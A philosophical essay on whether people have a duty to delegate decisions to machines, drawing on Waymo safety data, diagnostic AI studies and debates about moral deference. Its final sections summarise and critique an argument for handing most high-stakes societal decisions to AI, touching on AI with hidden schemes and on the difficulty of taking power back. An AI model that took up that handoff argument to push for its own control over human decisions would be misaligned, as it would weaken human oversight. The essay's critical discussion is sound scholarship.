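In a well-known American case, using a new device became a legal duty. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Several other tugs had heard a warning on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Few companies supplied their tugs with radios at the time. In 1932 the appeal court judge Learned Hand ruled that this common practice did not excuse the lack of receivers. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

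Hand expressed the reasoning as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. People have a duty to take a precaution when its burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. If the precaution makes the harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, *P* is the reduction in probability.

A radio only gives the captain information, and he still decides whether to head for harbour. The *T. J. Hooper* case is therefore a precedent for a duty to consult. But under Hand's formula, the precaution could also be a machine that makes the decision itself.

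Suppose the people in charge make 1 serious error per 10,000 decisions, a machine makes 0.4, and each error costs its victims $1,000,000. The expected loss per decision is $100 if the people decide and $40 if the machine does. Delegation saves $60 per decision, so it is obligatory only if its full burden is below $60 per decision.

This compares the machine with people as they work now, but people may be able to improve. If a checklist would cut their errors to 0.5 per 10,000 at a burden of $10 per decision, the total cost of keeping the decision in human hands falls from $100 to $60. The machine's errors still cost $40, so a duty to delegate now requires its burden to be below $20 rather than $60, even though the machine is still safer. A human who takes the machine's advice is another alternative to compare it with.

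The error rates also have to be right. In a trial of 100,000 decisions, the people would make about ten serious errors. A machine that was no better than they are would still make four or fewer about 3% of the time, by luck. If a company tries out ten such machines, the chance that at least one does that well is about one in four. The company would then buy a machine that had only been lucky and tell its clients, in good faith, that it was the safest.

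### What belongs in the burden

The price of the software is the easiest part of the burden to count. The company must also pay for updates, for checking the machine's record, and for people who can take over when it breaks down. Some burdens fall on people outside the company, such as workers who lose their jobs, or patients who later need a doctor whose skills have faded from lack of use. The calculation must include these burdens even if the company never pays for them, and it must subtract any burden that delegation removes. If night work is making the nurses ill, the improvement in their health counts in favour of using the machine, which was Moor's point about dull and dangerous jobs.

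How much a professional's wish to decide should count is less obvious. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an article from the medical ethics institute at Tübingen, gives it very little weight. Doctors have discretion because it helps them serve their patients, so they have no claim to keep it when something else serves patients better. A patient's autonomy, by contrast, lets her refuse treatment for bad reasons or for none, because it is her life. On this view, a night nurse's wish to decide hardly counts against using a safer system, but the old woman's request that nobody ring her daughter counts heavily.

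When a doctor no longer decides, patients may also lose someone they can trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. A burglar who has watched a house for a month relies on its owner to leave at nine without trusting her. A man who has seen the same doctor for fifteen years trusts her because he believes that she cares what happens to him and that he could blame her if she let him down. On Hatherley's view, a machine has no goodwill and cannot bear an obligation, so a patient who has to depend on it loses a valuable relationship.

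Hand's formula can include this loss if we put a figure on it. In the example, the trust would have to be worth at least $60 per decision, less the machine's other burdens, to cancel the duty. That seems plausible for a long illness but much less so for reading an X-ray, since most patients never meet the person who reads it. Many philosophers would refuse to price some of these items at all. They would say the old woman's refusal limits what the company may do to her and should not be counted as a burden of $45 or $75. The formula works best for risks that a decision-maker imposes on other people, and less well when the person at risk is the one who objects.

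### Human drivers

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard applied the argument to driving in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017). They argued that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to third parties. Compared with those cars, every human would drive like a drunk, and nobody would license a robot that drove that way.

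When they wrote, no car met this condition. The best evidence that some now do comes from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 24 September 2026 Waymo announced results for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of June, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison group was everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

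| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates count every crash regardless of who was at fault. According to Waymo, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but they still had about 180. Sparrow and Howard's argument is about third parties, and the figures show a similar reduction for them. Waymo's cars had 24 injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, compared with the 201 expected at the human rate.

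An independent study supports these results, which matters because the company has an interest in them. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*. The paper uses the reports that companies must file with the federal government and includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

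The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute had to use mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot tell how safe their cars are.

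The study bears on the worry that cautious machines might be dangerous among human drivers, as they were in the half-automated harbour. If other drivers could not cope with Waymo's cars, they would probably rear-end them more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers were, and rear-ended others 91% less often. At least on these streets, there is no sign of an early stage in which each new machine makes the roads more dangerous.

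Critics have several complaints about the comparison:

- The cars did not use freeways during the institute's study, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's own figures are also for surface streets only, so neither set of results supports a duty to delegate motorway driving.
- Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo points out that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.
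- Many of the human drivers were in old cars. Some critics think the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent models with human drivers. This is the right kind of reply, but it comes from research in which the company took part.
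- Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people never report. If we undo this correction, the reduction is still roughly three quarters.

Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they have fewer of them, although the fall in serious injuries makes this likely.

These figures give a city a strong reason to license such cars. It is harder to determine whether they give any particular driver a duty to stop driving, because the comparison group includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A driver with less than about a sixth of the average injury rate would be safer than the machine, and a careful, sober driver may be closer to that rate than the average driver is. The injury rate for careful, sober drivers can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

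Hand's formula also gives a modest result for an average driver. Delegating prevents 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If an injury crash costs $100,000 on average (an invented figure), this is worth 31 cents a mile. On a ten-mile trip, she ought to take the driverless taxi if it adds less than about $3 to the cost of driving. That limit is lower if we leave out her own injuries. People drive billions of miles in a large city each year, so at the same rate delegating is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the city. The duty may therefore be weak for the driver on each trip but strong for the authority that decides which cars may use the roads.

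### Doctors

In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch defend a similar obligation in medicine. As Hatherley quotes them, a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source "should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts" with it. They call this obligation *prima facie*, roughly meaning *pro tanto*, and much of their paper is about the considerations against it. A doctor who can't see how a system reached its verdict can't explain it to the patient, who then has less information when deciding what she wants.

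The Tübingen article reaches a similar position from the doctor's role. If decisions made with a system's help are demonstrably better for patients, the doctor has no right to ignore the system. She may depart from its advice, and sometimes must, but she needs an argument that the advice is wrong for the particular patient. The article requires only that she consult the system. That limit is hard to maintain if the machine is much better, because a doctor who may depart from its advice only when she can show that it is mistaken will approve it in most cases.

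A 2019 systematic review concluded that machines already matched doctors on some diagnostic tasks, but Hatherley notes that only 14 of the 31,587 articles its search returned tested both on the same data. Researchers have since made more direct comparisons. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the doctor or machine had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Their system was right in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% in its most expensive setting. Experienced doctors attempted some of the same cases and got 20% right.

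The gap is less impressive than it looks because the doctors were generalists working on cases that a journal had chosen for their difficulty, and they were not allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, as a sensible doctor would. In another 2025 study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. The actors consulted either Google's system or one of twenty primary care doctors by text message, a format few doctors usually work in. The system diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on most measures, including some for empathy.

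In a 2025 version of *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested a language model under conditions closer to ordinary practice, using the written records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model outperformed two senior doctors on the same records. But it was not responsible for the patients' care, and someone else had already examined them and written down what mattered.

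None of these studies measured harm. To apply Hand's formula, we would need to know how many patients died or became sicker because of a wrong decision, which diagnostic accuracy reflects only indirectly. A machine might be right more often and still make worse mistakes, for instance by missing a heart attack where a doctor would miss a sprain. The evidence for Waymo is injury data from real roads, whereas the evidence for machine diagnosis is mostly examination results. The safety premise is therefore much better supported for driverless taxis than for general diagnosis, even though the reported gap between machine and human is often larger in medicine.

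### Weapons

Two articles from 2010 are often cited together as the military form of the argument, although they defend different claims. In *Moral Predators*, Bradley Strawser argues that a commander may not expose a soldier to lethal risk without a good reason, and so has a duty to use an unmanned aircraft if it can do the job as well and as justly. But a human pilot flies Strawser's aircraft remotely and decides when to fire, so the duty is to move the soldier out of danger rather than to delegate decisions to a machine.

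In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that autonomous robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is clear who is in front of it, and it does not become frightened or vengeful. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He judged robots against the conduct of actual soldiers and did not expect perfection.

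If such a robot existed, the due-care argument for using it would be strong, because the civilians it spared would have had no say in the matter. But autonomous weapons have no public record like Waymo's, with a known number of decisions and a fair comparison group. Armies rarely publish their mistakes, and an enemy will try to deceive the robot, a problem that driverless taxis seldom face from pedestrians.

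Error rates per decision also leave out how many decisions are made. If a weapon makes 60% fewer mistakes per attack, but commanders attack more than two and a half times as often because their own soldiers are not at risk, more civilians will die than before. The same could in principle happen on the roads if cheap driverless taxis led people to travel more. Waymo claims that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the benefit, which understates its case. At Waymo's current injury rate, driverless cars could replace all human driving in these areas and cover five times the distance before injuries returned to their present level. An army could much more easily reach two and a half times as many attacks.

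### When a lower average hides new victims

A machine can reduce total harm while increasing the danger for some people. In a million decisions at the rates used above, human decision-makers make 100 serious errors and the machine makes 40. Suppose that 50,000 of those decisions concern patients with a rare condition, and that the humans make 5 of their errors in this group while the machine makes 15. Using the machine then reduces serious errors by 60% overall but triples the risk to these patients.

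Something like this may be happening near American schools. In 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The company says it has had no citations since March 2026.

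California also barred Waymo's cars from its freeways that year because several had driven into active construction zones. Waymo then recalled its software over closed lanes but reported no related collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that overall safety figures can be used as public relations and to play down rare cases like these, Infobae reports.

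A defender can reply that nearly every safety measure harms some people who would have been fine without it. Early passenger airbags saved many adults and killed some small children. The authorities kept the airbags and told parents to put children in the back seat. A similar adjustment would be better here than simply accepting the average. In the example, the human staff could keep the 50,000 unusual cases, making 5 errors, and the machine could handle the rest, making 25. The total would be 30 errors, fewer than either would make alone, and nobody would be at greater risk than before.

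This solution depends on recognising the unusual cases in advance. A company can keep its cars away from schools when buses are running, but not from hazards that nobody has noticed yet. If the group at higher risk can't be separated, its members have a serious complaint even though total harm has fallen, particularly if they were already worse off than others. They are entitled at least to have someone look for the problem, which means publishing results by group and place as well as the average.

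### Risks that people have not accepted

Some risks seem wrong to impose without consent, even if they are small. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* begins with five considerations that engineers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable: whether people understand it, whether they take it on freely, whether the benefits justify it, whether there is a safer alternative, and whether the risks and benefits are fairly shared. The essay then argues that a person must use a technology if doing so significantly lowers a risk of severe harm that she would otherwise impose on others without their consent, no alternative is considerably better or fairer, and the burden on her is not excessive.

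Lack of consent is therefore an objection to human drivers as well as to driverless cars. A pedestrian never agreed to share the street with driverless cars, teenage drivers or tired lorry drivers. If she is at risk whatever happens, her lack of consent is a reason to choose the smaller risk. For this reason, the essay would start with the drivers who endanger others most, such as people who drink or have certain medical conditions. It also assumes that driverless cars are far less reliable than human drivers, which was a fair judgement when it appeared but is no longer true of the best driverless cars.

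Human drivers do have one advantage, which is that most adults drive and so impose on one another roughly the risk they accept. With a fleet of driverless taxis, the company makes the profit and the pedestrian bears a risk, which is a good reason for the public to decide whether the fleet may operate. The public might set a very high standard. In a British survey that the essay cites, only 18% were comfortable with driverless cars as safe as the average driver, while 61% wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver or never to cause a serious collision. People are free to demand this, but the pedestrians whom human drivers injure in the meantime have not consented to the delay. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving thought that such systems might be ethically required if they reduced harm, but even it doubted that the law should force people to use them.

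The objection is much stronger when the person refusing the machine is the one at risk. A competent patient may choose a doctor she likes over a system that is more often right, and due care gives nobody a reason to stop her. The hospital owes her the offer of the better system and an honest account of the difference. The old woman may likewise tell the care company that she wants a nurse to decide, if she accepts that nurses miss more emergencies. She and her neighbours in the other flats can't make this choice for one another.

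### Driving well is not judging well

Waymo's cars are probably implicit ethical agents, because most of their safety comes from seeing well, keeping their distance and not getting distracted. Their record contains very few situations that required a choice between two people's lives, so it provides almost no evidence about machines that weigh moral considerations. Similarly, a system's skill at recognising pneumonia does not help to determine whether a particular patient would rather spend her last months at home.

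*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a computer might know that torture is wrong, but only superficially, because it has never felt pain and cannot grasp how bad pain is. The essay grants that computers need not make morally worse decisions than humans. If a computer is safer, its superficial understanding gives a patient or pedestrian little reason to prefer a human, since a driver who fully understands pain can still kill a cyclist while reading a message.

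The argument from safety thus succeeds most clearly where the machine needs no moral judgement. To extend it to artificial moral agents, we would have to count moral mistakes as we count injuries, which is difficult even in simple cases. Suppose that over a year the night nurses miss 10 emergencies and make 50 calls to relatives against the residents' wishes. The software misses 4 emergencies and makes 300 unwanted calls, so it is safer if we look only at emergencies. But because it misses 6 fewer emergencies and makes 250 more unwanted calls, it does less harm overall only if missing one emergency is worse than making about 42 unwanted calls.

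That number sets a priority among values, which Moor did not want computers to do, and no record of past performance can determine it. The care company can respect his exception by asking the residents how they would make the trade and setting the software accordingly. But the software will still have to judge, on a particular night, how muddled a voice has to sound before safety matters more than a refusal, and no resident will have given it an instruction that precise. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) objects to Moor on similar grounds, arguing that values are so intertwined with computer decision-making that people cannot choose the values themselves and leave only the rest to the machine.

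## The argument from deference to a better moral judge

A third argument for delegation applies when people agree on every error rate but disagree about which errors matter more. Moral deference means adopting another's moral verdict because they are more likely to be right, not because one sees the reasons oneself. If people sometimes have a duty to defer to a better moral judge, and a machine can be that judge, they may have a duty to defer to a machine.

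### Enoch on moral risk

In *A defense of moral deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that, other things being equal, people must minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose a doctor knows every medical fact about a confused patient and still can't decide whether she may treat him against his will. For years, a colleague has judged such cases better than she has. If the doctor follows her own view because she wants to make up her own mind, the patient bears the extra risk of being wronged. On Enoch's view, she is putting her moral independence before the person she may wrong. He concludes that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and is sometimes morally required.

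This extends due care from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about morality. The duty is pro tanto, because it holds only when other things are equal. The argument doesn't require the expert to be human, but the doctor does need good grounds for thinking that the expert judges better than she does. It also gives her a duty only to adopt the expert's verdict, which she then acts on herself. Delegation goes further, because the machine's verdict takes effect without her acting on it.

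### When an instruction binds

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz addressed the related question of when one person's instruction binds another. Under his *normal justification thesis*, a directive normally has authority over someone if she complies better with the reasons she already has by following it than by acting on her own view of them. For example, a walker on a glacier already has reason to avoid crevasses. If she avoids more of them by following her guide than by inspecting the snow herself, the guide has authority over her route. Raz also held that the instruction replaces her own weighing of the reasons. When the guide says "left", she shouldn't weigh that against the look of the snow, because the guide has already taken the snow into account.

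Raz added an *independence condition*, because in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. An aunt with excellent judgement might choose a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but this gives the aunt no authority to choose him.

Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, describes a case that can test both conditions, although he uses it to argue against moral machines. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three other people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued for most of his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in his own life he often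 put his family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that reproduces the advice of an expert panel very accurately. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

If, for example, Adam would choose rightly in 70% of such cases and the app in 90%, following the app would cut his risk of doing wrong from 30% to 10%. Enoch's argument then gives him a reason to follow it, as long as its mistakes are no worse than his own. The normal justification thesis gives the same result. Adam already has reasons to respect his father's wishes, to care about his father's remaining years and to consider the three patients, and he complies with them better by doing what the app suggests.

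But the app has only the information Adam gives it. He has to decide whether to mention that Zack's private conduct did not match his published views, and deciding which details are relevant is itself a moral judgement. If he leaves that detail out, he may get advice that is otherwise excellent but does not fit Zack's case.

Adam may also know something he can't easily put into the app. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account of when to rely on machines that outperform experts. On this account, the machine's verdict is weighty evidence to combine with whatever else one knows, whereas for Raz it replaces one's own reasoning. Suppose there are only two options, initially equally likely to be right, and Adam and the app make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the app is right about 79% of the time, not 90%, because Adam's contrary view is also evidence.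 He should still follow the app. But if a conversation with Zack last month makes Adam 95% sure, his evidence favors his answer by 19 to 1, while the app's verdict favors the other by 9 to 1. He is then right about two times in three and should overrule the app.

Raz could reply that the app has no authority when Adam has information of this kind. Either way, deference gives a reason to delegate only if the people in charge rarely have important information that the machine lacks, or can't tell when they do. An app that decided Zack's fate without asking Adam would not take the conversation into account.

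The independence condition is harder to apply. Adam could say that deciding for his father is part of being his son, and that Zack would have wanted him to do it. But Zack suffers most if Adam gets it wrong. The condition would protect Adam much more clearly if he were deciding whether to give up his job to nurse his father. It would hardly protect a hospital official dividing scarce organs among strangers, because the official has no personal stake in making the choice himself and the patients have a large stake in his getting it right.

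### What a borrowed verdict leaves out

The standard case against moral deference comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her character Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills holds that people have strong reasons not to form moral beliefs this way.

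Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills thinks moral understanding consists of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Without these abilities, Eleanor may not see whether the verdict also applies to chicken, or what to say to a farmer who asks what he has done wrong. Adam would be in the same position with his father's sister, since he could tell her only that the app had recommended it.

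Hills thinks virtue requires understanding. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* connects her view with Aristotle's comparison of the virtuous person to a carpenter's rule, which measures other things. Hills calls such a person "her own moral compass", rather than someone who just has access to one. A related worry comes from Kant, who thought morality requires people to act because of their duty. Someone who acts only because a friend told her to may do the right thing, but not for the right reason.

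*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) reviews other explanations of what might be wrong with deference, including that there is no moral knowledge, that testimony can't pass it on, and that relying on testimony damages one's character. Andreas Mogensen argues that people should live by values that express who they are, and that beliefs taken from others don't.

All this establishes that understanding is worth having. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees, but argues that the value of understanding doesn't make deference bad or show that people would do better to disregard reliable moral testimony. Eleanor wouldn't gain understanding by ignoring her friend, and she would go on eating meat. She could also accept the verdict today and work out the reasons later.

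In 2014 Robert Howell discussed "Google Morals", an imaginary service that answers moral questions. He thinks a borrowed moral belief may fit badly with the rest of a person's character. But in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* he also allows that deferring could be worse than finding out for oneself and still be what people should almost always do, because otherwise they are apt to do something impermissible. Hills herself accepts that people probably have most reason to defer in some situations.

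Moral understanding is valuable mostly to the person who decides, but a wrong decision often harms somebody else. If a nurse wrongly rings the old woman's daughter, the old woman has a serious complaint, even if the nurse thought hard about it. She has a much weaker complaint against a nurse who rightly didn't ring but could not explain why. Acting rightly towards others therefore seems to matter more than understanding when the two conflict. Hills's argument also has less force against institutions, because the care company has no moral character of its own to perfect, though it does need staff who can recognise when the software has made a terrible mistake.

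People may be suspicious of moral deference for a reason that wouldn't apply to a superior machine. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Luc asks Sarah, whom he considers an expert in geography, where Tartu is. Nobody finds it odd that he believes her when she says it's in Estonia, but it would seem odd if he accepted her moral views on meat just as readily. According to the paper, this is because deferring on a moral question usually looks like deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, the oddity should fade once a machine has clearly shown that it judges better.

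Luc can check a map, but it is less clear how Adam could check the app's moral judgement. Sarah McGrath thinks that identifying people with superior moral judgement is very difficult, and Paulina Sliwa considers it practically impossible. Adam can compare the app's advice with that of an expert panel, but he then needs a reason to think that the panel is right. A partial solution is for people to check some moral judgements later, when they are calmer or better informed. If Adam looked back at a hundred past decisions and found that he now agreed with the app in most of the cases where they had differed, he would have some evidence that it was the better judge by his own standards.

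Enoch has another explanation of the discomfort. Moral judgements are often tied to emotions, which respond to particular things, such as a patient's fear, whereas a person who defers responds only to the information that something is wrong. He thinks people are uneasy about relying on opaque evidence in morality generally, and deference is one example. This explanation is compatible with a duty to defer, because a good person may regret that she can't see what the expert sees and still do what the expert advises.

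A machine could also explain its verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony and argues that the cooperative kind can produce moral understanding. If Adam asked the app why his father's private conduct mattered, put objections to it and followed the answers, he might come to see the reasons himself, and he would then no longer be deferring. The explanation would have to contain good reasons that Adam can grasp, but it wouldn't have to describe how the app actually reached its verdict. This works better for Adam, who has an evening to think, than for a nurse with two minutes.

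### Sparrow on decisions that belong to someone

Sparrow, who co-wrote the argument against human driving, thinks that Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide what to do about a noise in his car. Neither Brian nor Charles seems shallow, because anyone with the right skills could do the sum or diagnose the engine for them, but Adam's moral problem is his own and no one else can take his place. Sparrow takes this idea from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who calls it "the personal in ethics". It means that Adam can't escape responsibility by following advice, and that any remorse he later feels will be about his decision and not the app's deliberations. It doesn't mean that any answer he approves of is correct.

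Sparrow agrees that people can seek moral advice, but thinks its value depends on who gives it. Advice from someone who has faced the same decision about her own father can reveal what is at stake. A sentence that is profound when a moral exemplar says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. People judge an adviser's wisdom by her life, her face, her voice and her willingness to stand behind her words. A machine has no life that could show it understands grief, and no output can settle whether its apparent seriousness is real. Sparrow concludes that people can't distinguish wise machines from foolish ones, so neither word applies to them. Machines can't act ethically either, because no decision is ever theirs in the way the decision about Zack is Adam's.

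Sparrow is right that Adam remains responsible, but Adam can be responsible and still have a duty to defer. If he ignores good advice and his father suffers for it, his remorse will be just as much about his own decision. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) similarly argues that people can't offload moral judgement onto machines that can't bear responsibility. Someone must therefore answer for the choice to rely on the machine, but that choice could still be right.

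Sparrow's account of advice is a larger obstacle. He denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, so he would reject the figures of 70% and 90%. But he accepts that ethical questions have right and wrong answers, that some people are more ethical than others, and that machines' choices can convey more or less respect for people. It is hard to accept all this and still deny that one adviser could be right more often than another, though comparing them may be difficult and imprecise.

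His argument also fits some decisions better than others. Plausibly, only Adam can decide as Zack's son. But when an official allocates organs, people usually want the outcome not to depend on which official is on duty. Delegation mostly concerns whole classes of decisions in institutions, so Sparrow's best example is far from the typical case.

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2023) replies that dilemmas are only a small part of moral life. People usually know what they ought to do and fail to do it because they are selfish, impulsive, weak-willed or distracted. A machine that is never selfish or distracted could act better than people in many ordinary situations without being wise. But this supports giving it decisions where the right answer is already fairly clear, and people need a moral expert mainly where it isn't.

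### A machine that defers to us

The argument becomes strange if the machine itself defers to people. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a "moral decision machine" with an enormous database of human moral decisions from hundreds of years. Each entry records the physical facts of the situation and what the person did. When the machine faces a new situation, it gathers the facts, finds the entry that matches in every relevant respect and does the same thing. In a hostage crisis, for instance, it might begin by copying a patient negotiator. If the hostage-taker refuses to give up, the situation no longer matches, and the next search may return an entry in which a more aggressive negotiator decided to storm the building.

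Gudmunsen argues that this machine would respond adequately to moral reasons even though it had no feelings or consciousness and might be unable to identify the reasons. It would sometimes act erratically or make bad mistakes, but so do the people it copies. Gudmunsen is replying to those who think a machine needs some special inner quality to act well. Gudmunsen objects, however, that the machine treats what somebody once did as conclusive. If moral deference undermines autonomy, the machine isn't autonomous, can't be responsible and so isn't a moral agent in Gudmunsen's demanding sense. The same may be true of systems that learn from human feedback and, less clearly, of language models, which learn from human text.

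A nurse who defers to the moral decision machine is really deferring to some earlier nurse, who may have been no wiser than she is, and this is what matters for whether she has a duty to delegate. Even a perfect copy of the earlier nurse's judgment would be wrong as often as that nurse was. The machine might still help people who judge worse than average, or who are too tired to judge well that night.

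A different machine could do better by pooling many judgements. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A machine that pooled the opinions of slaveholders, for example, would have reproduced their prejudices.

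### Handing off to machines that reflect

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants machines that would correct such shared mistakes. The essay appeared in June in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where Bentham's Bulldog was a visiting scholar. It is the most far-reaching current version of the argument from deference. It defends handoff, the transfer of most of a society's high-stakes decisions to AI systems.

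Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons. The first is virtue. Evolution produced humans without any moral aim, but designers can build machines with moral aims, so machines could in principle become far more compassionate and scrupulous than people. Bentham's Bulldog adds that AI systems are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. The second is intelligence, which a civilisation would need to divide up resources in space or defend itself against dangerous new technologies. The third is speed, because rapid technological change may require good decisions faster than any human could make them.

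None of these would make the machines correct inherited moral errors if they only preserved current human values. According to the essay, they should therefore consider moral arguments and change their priorities when the arguments are good. Nearly every past society practised some serious injustice, and ours is probably no exception. Most people have never considered the suffering of wild animals, for example, and future people might neglect a far greater number of conscious digital minds. Advice alone might not help, because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for instance, still eat it.

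Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing off most critical decisions:

- Alignment: there must be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden schemes, either from consistently good behaviour when they could misbehave or from research into their inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: the systems should want to find moral truths and sometimes hold views that people don't. Philosophers could judge whether they are better than the best humans.
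- No lock-in: they must remain willing to revise their values.
- Coherence: their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons. According to Bentham's Bulldog, current systems lack this, and Claude, Anthropic's model, is not coherent enough to be president.
- Intelligence: they must be capable enough for the decisions they take over, and immensely superior to people before they take over most of them.
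- Testing: they should first do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise on high-stakes decisions for a period before taking them over.

The conditions on aptitude and testing face the difficulty McGrath raises about human experts. A company's accounts show whether it made money, but no similar record shows whether a machine's moral views about wild animals are right. If the machine holds a view that no philosopher shares, the philosophers assessing it must judge whether the view is a discovery or a mistake, which is the kind of judgment they hoped to get from the machine. They could still check its arguments step by step, which would give them some evidence even if they could never have found the arguments themselves.

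The essay also answers several objections. One is that handoff would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand power to elected representatives, that voting may be valuable mainly for the decisions it produces, and that human control might disenfranchise vast numbers of digital minds. People could also keep the solar system and let the machines decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Another objection is that a company or government could seize power through its own system. Governments could prevent this by requiring the leading models from different developers to agree on a plan. A third is that handoff could lock in bad institutions. Human rule can do the same, and an early handoff should include a legal procedure for taking power back.

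That last reply seems hasty, because people in charge can hand over power whenever they choose, but taking it back from systems with far greater cognitive abilities would probably require those systems' cooperation. The two arrangements are equally reversible only if the alignment condition holds.

Another objection is that people should keep the final say and consult the machines. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving an amateur a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison assumes that everyone knows who the better player is. A veto is also more useful when the player might secretly be trying to lose. If each mistaken veto loses 1 unit and each justified one prevents a loss of 100, then 99 out of 100 vetoes could be mistaken and the overall result would still be a small gain.

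### An obligation or a preferred future?

The essay's title contains the word "should", but most of its argument compares the value of three possible futures. In the best one, society pursues the right values. In the second, it pursues a good compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge, nobody guides society by any particular set of values. The author guesses that the second has less than 10% of the value of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second.

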